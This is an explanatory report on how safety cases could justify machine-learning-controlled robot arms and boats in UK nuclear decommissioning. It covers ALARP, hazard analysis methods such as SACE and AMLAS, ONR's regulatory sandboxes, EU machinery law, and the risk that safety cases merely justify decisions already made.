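Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a safety case template for a whole robot. Its top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. This claim depends on a study of the alternatives, a hazard analysis, the safety requirements that follow from that analysis, and evidence that the design meets them. It also depends on how the site manages the robot and on compliance with standards. They consider the hazard analysis probably the most crucial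 task and insist that it cover the actual job and location, so a supplier's analysis of the arm alone is not enough.

### What ALARP demands

British safety law treats some remaining risks as too high to accept, except in exceptional circumstances. Below that level, the operator must still reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

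An operator can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, not just slightly higher. If a £2,000 light beam would prevent a torn glove every few years, the operator would have to fit it. Rebuilding the glovebox for several million pounds to prevent one tear in a thousand years would probably be grossly disproportionate.

Anderson and Dennis explain that operators can normally satisfy ALARP by following recognised good practice and standards, and need to compare costs and benefits only where these do not fit. There is little good practice to follow for a learned arm. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still emerging, and not yet validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. The operator therefore has to compare the learned arm directly with the alternatives, often with little real-world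 data.

The comparison covers the whole life of the system. A slow method may be very safe from day to day but leave waste in an ageing glovebox for another ten years. ONR expects operators to consider such long-term effects, so a faster robot can count as a safety improvement even if each job carries slightly more risk.

### Three ways to justify a learned component

Operators can rarely rely on an AI component by itself, so they will mainly have to justify the system around it. Adelard identifies three claims they could make. The first is that the component's failures are tolerable because they can't cause a hazard. The second is that its failures could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system prevent it. The third is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI removes a larger risk. A single robot may need all three claims for different hazards.

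The claim that failures are harmless suits a component with very limited authority. Suppose a network only chooses the order in which an arm picks up items, and a conventional program performs each movement. If engineers can show that every possible order is safe, a poor choice wastes time but hurts nobody. Adelard expects this argument to work only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems, because engineers have to know every possible output and show that the system stays safe with each one.

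A policy that moves the arm would fail this test. Adelard suggests that a robot could qualify if it is physically confined to an area where it cannot cause a hazard. A glovebox confines the arm, but the arm can tear the gloves that form part of the barrier. Harmlessness alone also doesn't satisfy ALARP. Adelard points out that a random number generator with limited outputs would be just as harmless, so the operator still has to show that the network does the job better than a conventional program.

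If the operator instead claims that other parts of the system prevent the harm, most of the evidence has to come from the monitors, filters, barriers and people around the policy. Adelard warns that engineers may not have listed every hazard the network could cause, and that it may be unclear what failures the other parts should detect. In the glovebox, a rule that the pipe must not cross a given boundary defines failure clearly, without reference to the policy. A rule that the item must go in the right container needs an independent measurement, such as a radiation reading.

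The third claim compares risks. In the invented example below, a worker who reaches into the gloves has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injury per job. Going in to free a jammed robot is ten times as dangerous, at 1 in 200.

| Method | Jobs in which someone has to go in | Chance of injury per job |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, through the gloves | Not applicable | 1 in 2,000 |
| Learned arm | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40,000 |
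| Teleoperated arm | 1 in 400 | 1 in 80,000 |

The learned arm is 20 times safer than working by hand. That advantage would disappear if someone had to go in to recover from a failure on one job in ten, so Adelard wants the comparison to include recovery work. Comparing the learned arm only with manual work would still make it look too good, because the teleoperated arm is safer than both. To justify the learned arm, the operator would need some other benefit, such as emptying the glovebox years earlier.

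Changing a component's role can also make it easier to justify. Adelard suggests running a network alongside an operator to flag disagreements, with the operator making the final decision. A network that labels waste in this way doesn't need to be as reliable as one that directs the arm. It could still make things worse if operators checked less carefully because they expected the network to catch their mistakes.

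A glovebox operator might therefore argue that the order in which the arm picks up items doesn't affect safety, that a monitor protects the window, and that the few remaining failures are acceptable because the arm keeps workers' hands out of the box. If no monitor can protect the gloves, the safety case depends more on the last claim, and the operator needs a credible estimate of how often the arm would tear a glove.

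### The RAICo glovebox, step by step

Mulvana and colleagues have made the most detailed public attempt at such a case, for RAICo's glovebox. Because the AI controller existed only on paper, they could analyse a realistic design without putting a real project at risk. They intended their work to feed into ONR's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the regulator and industry examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it.

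The team followed SACE, a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments. Researchers in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme published it in 2022. It has eight stages and works alongside the conventional safety analysis, which still covers faults such as a broken motor. They chose SACE over alternatives such as UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, partly because it was not tied to one industry.

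The first stage is to define the operating context. The engineers described the conditions inside the glovebox, what the robot could do by itself, and the situations in which it would have to make a decision. These descriptions depend on one another, so a small change to one often meant rewriting the others. The team recorded each change and the reason for it.

The team soon had far more activities than they could analyse, and kept four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying an object. The first two recur throughout the robot's work, so their analysis applies to many other tasks. The team recognised that passing items out of the glovebox without human control was hazardous, but left it out because they did not think current technology could do it.

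In the second stage, after listing the robot's options at each decision point, the engineers compared the real states with those recorded by the software. Suppose an arm is carrying an object and has to decide whether to continue. If its mounting frame is in the way and the software has recorded this, the arm can stop. If the frame is in the way but the software has recorded a clear path, the arm continues and hits the frame. If the path is clear but the software has recorded an obstruction, the arm stops unnecessarily, which is inconvenient but much less serious.

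This comparison produced many possible outcomes, so the team rated their severity and concentrated on those that could injure people. It described each serious outcome as a hazardous scenario made up of an activity, a condition and an action. In the mounting-frame scenario, the arm is moving with an object, the frame is in its path, and the arm keeps moving. The collision could damage the frame and break the glovebox containment.

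The third stage turns each hazardous scenario into a requirement. For example, the arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the mounting frame while travelling. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination, so the requirement is to ensure that the correct tool is attached before grasping.

Neither requirement mentions AI, and engineers could meet much of both without it. A coded connector could identify the tool. The frame is bolted in place, so a conventional program could use the joint sensors to calculate the arm's distance from it. Mulvana and colleagues note that the frame requirement could also lead to requirements for the robot's vision system. A camera would help most with an object that sticks out beyond the gripper.

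"Safe separation" also needs a number before anyone can test it. Engineers could calculate it at a later stage, in the same way as the smallest gap the glovebox monitor allows.

### What the glovebox study found

The project was about 40 per cent complete when Mulvana and colleagues published their account in February 2024. They had finished the first two stages and begun to derive requirements. The study therefore shows how to find hazards in an AI-controlled glovebox, but not whether anyone could collect enough evidence to control them.

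They expected an AI safety case to take at least as much effort as the conventional safety case prepared alongside it, which would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. Later projects should take less because engineers could reuse the analysis and would have more experience. An operator deciding whether to automate one old glovebox should still include the extra work when comparing automation with teleoperation.

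The most serious gap is that SACE gave the team no method for checking whether they had considered every relevant condition in the glovebox, so they relied on peer review. Reviewers can spot an omission only if they think of the missing condition themselves, and people who have worked on similar gloveboxes may well overlook the same things. If a condition is not listed, the team writes no scenario, requirement or test for it, and the safety case can still look complete.

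The team, which had set out to support an AI glovebox, also found that many of the decisions it had given to the AI could easily be handled by fixed, pre-defined automation. It warned that adding AI could make an otherwise robust system less safe, and that the wish to make a process autonomous should not outweigh the drawbacks. Giving a decision to a conventional program also removes it from the part of the safety case that is hardest to support.

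Mulvana and colleagues concluded that engineers can't apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the analysis drives the design. But they observed that hardly any nuclear project starts from scratch, and their own had fixed hardware from the beginning. They suggest taking account of known hardware early, which reduces the number of scenarios. If the analysis then shows that the arm needs more room than the glovebox has, the remaining options are to restrict the robot's task or abandon the idea.

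British rules also fitted poorly. Guidance on nuclear safety cases mostly covers whole sites and facilities rather than a single robot, and the team found some incompatibilities with current licence conditions. It recommended that the committees advising operators on nuclear safety include someone who understands AI in detail.

### York's arm and the assurance of reinforcement learning

RAICo then funded AID, a project with a physical arm and a trained controller. It began at the University of York in 2024 under Richard Hawkins, who had also worked on the RAICo glovebox case. Imrie and Stefanakos write that the team modelled its test bed on RAICo's equipment, using a UR16e industrial arm, and built a matching simulation in the robotics simulator Gazebo.

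In the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), the team began with a functional failure analysis, which works out how each function of the arm could fail, what would happen and how severe the result would be. The team then applied a hazard and operability study to the learned controller. In such a study, engineers use guide words to imagine how a signal could go wrong. The table applies typical guide words to the command that opens the gripper over a tray.

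| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The gripper never opens | The arm withdraws with the pellet still in its grip |
| Commission | The gripper opens when it should stay closed | The pellet falls during the move |
| Early | The gripper opens above the tray | The pellet chips and releases dust |
| Late | The gripper opens as the arm withdraws | The pellet is dragged across the tray |
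| Value | The gripper opens only partway | The pellet jams between the fingers |

The guide words make the search more systematic because engineers have to consider each one for each signal. But someone still has to imagine the result, and the guide words are less suited to finding mistakes that develop over a long series of individually reasonable commands.

The team used these analyses to write top-level safety requirements and linked each one to how severe the consequences of breaking it would be. It then began to apply AMLAS, a York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Engineers using AMLAS derive requirements for the learned component from the safety requirements for the whole system, then collect evidence about the training data, the training process, and how the component performs in tests.

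Reinforcement learning complicates this process because it has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. The simulator largely determines what the arm learns, so the York researchers' evidence has to cover the simulator as well. They would also need to justify the reward. According to Adelard, this means showing that a policy that meets all the requirements would also earn the highest reward. In the earlier pellet example, dropping the pellet scored more than lowering it, so the reward would fail this check before training began.

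The York arm tests AMLAS harder than a design on paper could, but the published results are more about the method than the arm. Imrie and Stefanakos reported in June 2025 that they still planned to apply AMLAS more comprehensively. They describe the hazard analyses and the test bed but give no failure rate or completed safety case. Hawkins and his colleagues have shown what evidence a glovebox arm that uses machine learning would need, but much of that evidence is not yet public.

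### A safety case that makes no claim for the network

Anderson and Dennis avoid most of these difficulties by not relying on machine learning for safety. Their template safety case is for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. A trained image classifier helps the boat navigate, and other learned components may have helped develop its route planning. The safety case covers a collision with the pond or its contents. They assume a collision would cause a dose below 2 millisieverts (a unit of radiation risk to the body) and consider the same approach suitable for doses of 2 to 20 millisieverts.

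Anderson and Dennis's simplest protection is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can calculate how often this mechanism will fail, and they are reasonably certain that an operator could use it now. They say the boat should not touch things too often, because frequent stops would wear out the switches and tempt operators to ignore or disable them.

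They also propose a more capable protection that could steer the boat away. It pairs the image classifier with a conventional sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, and a rule-based program takes avoiding action if either detects an obstacle. If the sensor missed one obstacle in 1,000, the classifier missed one in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But the operator could count on only the sensor's one in 1,000, because the safety case makes no claim for the classifier. The classifier could still improve safety in practice, provided its false alarms do not cause the program to steer the boat into something else.

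Engineers could formally verify the rules of this second design, but Anderson and Dennis consider the available tools too immature for a nuclear site. They expect this verification to become feasible in the medium term.

The York hazard analysis started from almost the opposite assumption, that the autonomous system is responsible for all safety. This is a sensible way to find requirements because engineers can't dismiss a hazard by assuming that a person will intervene. But a final safety case based on it would require the learned controller to be far more reliable than anyone can currently show. The pond design avoids this problem, but it works partly because a boat without power does little harm, which is not always true of a glovebox arm.

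An operator could combine the two approaches by using York's analysis to list the hazards, assigning as many as possible to simple mechanisms, and making a claim for the learned controller only where nothing simpler works. The hazards left to the learned controller would probably include contact between the pipe and a loose glove, which is also the hazard with the weakest evidence.

### Where nuclear regulators stand in late 2026

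Britain regulates nuclear safety by setting goals. The operator has to show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP but can choose how to achieve this, so no rule forbids a learned component. ONR regards this approach as an advantage over systems that depend on detailed rules, which take time to catch up with new technology. However, operators also have no checklist that would guarantee acceptance.

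ONR's first AI sandbox, in 2023, examined two applications. A second ran for seven months until March 2026, with partners including the Environment Agency, Sellafield Ltd, Nuclear Restoration Services and the University of York. One group studied networks that look for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other studied networks for characterising and sorting nuclear waste. The participants built a mock safety case around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

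They found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that acceptance would depend on the detailed design and how much assurance the operator provides.

The sorting example shows why that detail matters. At present, people identify particular items by eye and check them with a gamma detector, and no errors in this process have sent waste down the wrong route. The network would replace the visual step. It currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, and the gamma detector would then verify their radioactivity. If the gamma detector checks only those items, it will catch a harmless item that the network picked out by mistake but not a radioactive one that the network missed. The operator would need a further check on everything left behind.

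The sandbox covered only narrow applications, in which a fixed network trained on labelled examples performs a single image-analysis task. In some, the network had no major role in safety because later steps would catch many of its errors. None used a learned policy to move a robot arm beside a glove, so the favourable finding provides little evidence about such a robot.

ONR wants to move gradually from uses with little autonomy and little effect on safety to more demanding ones. This approach follows a diagram that classifies AI systems by their autonomy and by how serious a failure would be. The diagram appears in principles that the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published in 2024. These principles are general and cover the use of existing engineering practice, human and organisational factors, the design of the system around the AI, management of the AI throughout its life,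 and documentation of the safety argument.

Adelard proposes a similar order. It divides AI systems into those that inform, those that advise, those with limited control (such as adjusting one valve) and those with full autonomy. It recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for the first three before attempting the last. An arm that plans its own sequence of movements around a glovebox would probably be in the last group. Adelard also suggests that operators begin with systems that have no safety role, and its companion route map for ONR discusses possible examples.

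ONR's view of AI is now slightly more favourable than the findings of the research it commissioned. According to ONR, that research found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but found that many applications are possible when AI is combined with conventional technology. ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some cases.

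Operators also have to get the evidence from their suppliers. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, but the operator remains legally accountable and needs enough expertise to judge the product. ONR advises operators to settle these matters early. An operator who buys the arm first could find that nobody outside the supplier can inspect the evidence for a central claim.

### European law and international standards

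The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the directive under which manufacturers currently use ISO 10218. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, as well as systems of this kind that are built into a machine and perform safety functions.

Whether the rule applies depends on what the learned component does. A learned person-detector that triggers a protective stop performs a safety function, but a policy that only moves the arm while a conventional monitor keeps it within limits generally does not. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of the safety functions. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network that never changes after training, so a cautious manufacturer would ask the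 assessment body before finishing the design.

The Regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety, and it does not apply in Great Britain. It could still affect British sites because they buy robot arms from manufacturers who also sell in the EU.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, gives guidance rather than requirements. It classifies AI components by how a system uses them and whether existing safety methods can deal with them. A small network that reads three temperature sensors might need only a few extra measures, whereas a vision-language-action model would probably fall into the class for which no adequate methods are known. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. Even with a complete set of requirements, a safety case would still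 need evidence about the particular glovebox.

### Whether a safety case only justifies a decision already made

Critics argue that people who write safety cases look for evidence that a system is safe because that is the conclusion they have to reach. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case did not identify the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

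Some of the same conditions apply to an AI glovebox. In their template, Anderson and Dennis assume that an earlier study found an autonomous robot necessary. This is reasonable for an example, but it omits the choice most open to bias. In a real project, a company may have spent several years and millions of pounds on the robot before anyone writes the final argument. The regulator also has a stake, since one of the sandbox's two aims was to accelerate the use of AI.

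The main safeguard is independent challenge. ONR states that a separate regulatory team will assess any real application, so the people who helped develop an idea in the sandbox will not decide whether to permit it. Mulvana and colleagues suggest that a panel representing the customer and the regulator could check each stage of SACE. This would be a stronger check than the peer review they used, particularly if the panel could reject the AI and recommend a teleoperated arm, but it would be weakened if everyone on the panel had already supported the project.

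Authors can also write down the reasons a claim might be false. Beside the claim "the arm will not tear a glove", they could record that nobody has tested gloves older than 20 years, that the network's training data include no swollen containers, and that the hazard list relies on peer review. Each doubt then needs evidence, a restriction on the robot's use, or an explicit decision to accept it. This makes it harder to hide a weakness, although authors may still list only the doubts they know how to answer.

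Monitoring in service provides evidence that the people writing the safety case can't choose in advance. ONR suggests using strict controls during early operation and relaxing those that prove unnecessary. It expects operators to watch for changes in the AI's behaviour and in the data it receives. Suppose the safety case assumes that the policy triggers the boundary monitor in 5 per cent of jobs, but it triggers it in 12 of the first 100. If the assumption were right, 12 or more would occur less than one time in 100. The operator should investigate, even though the monitor stopped the arm every time and no glove was torn.

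These replies answer the criticism only if the safety case can lead to a refusal. Before the first job, the operator and the independent reviewers could agree on which results would stop the work, such as a torn glove, more than ten monitor interventions in 100 jobs, or any item in the wrong container. Otherwise, a team under pressure to continue could explain each bad result as an exception and revise the argument to fit.
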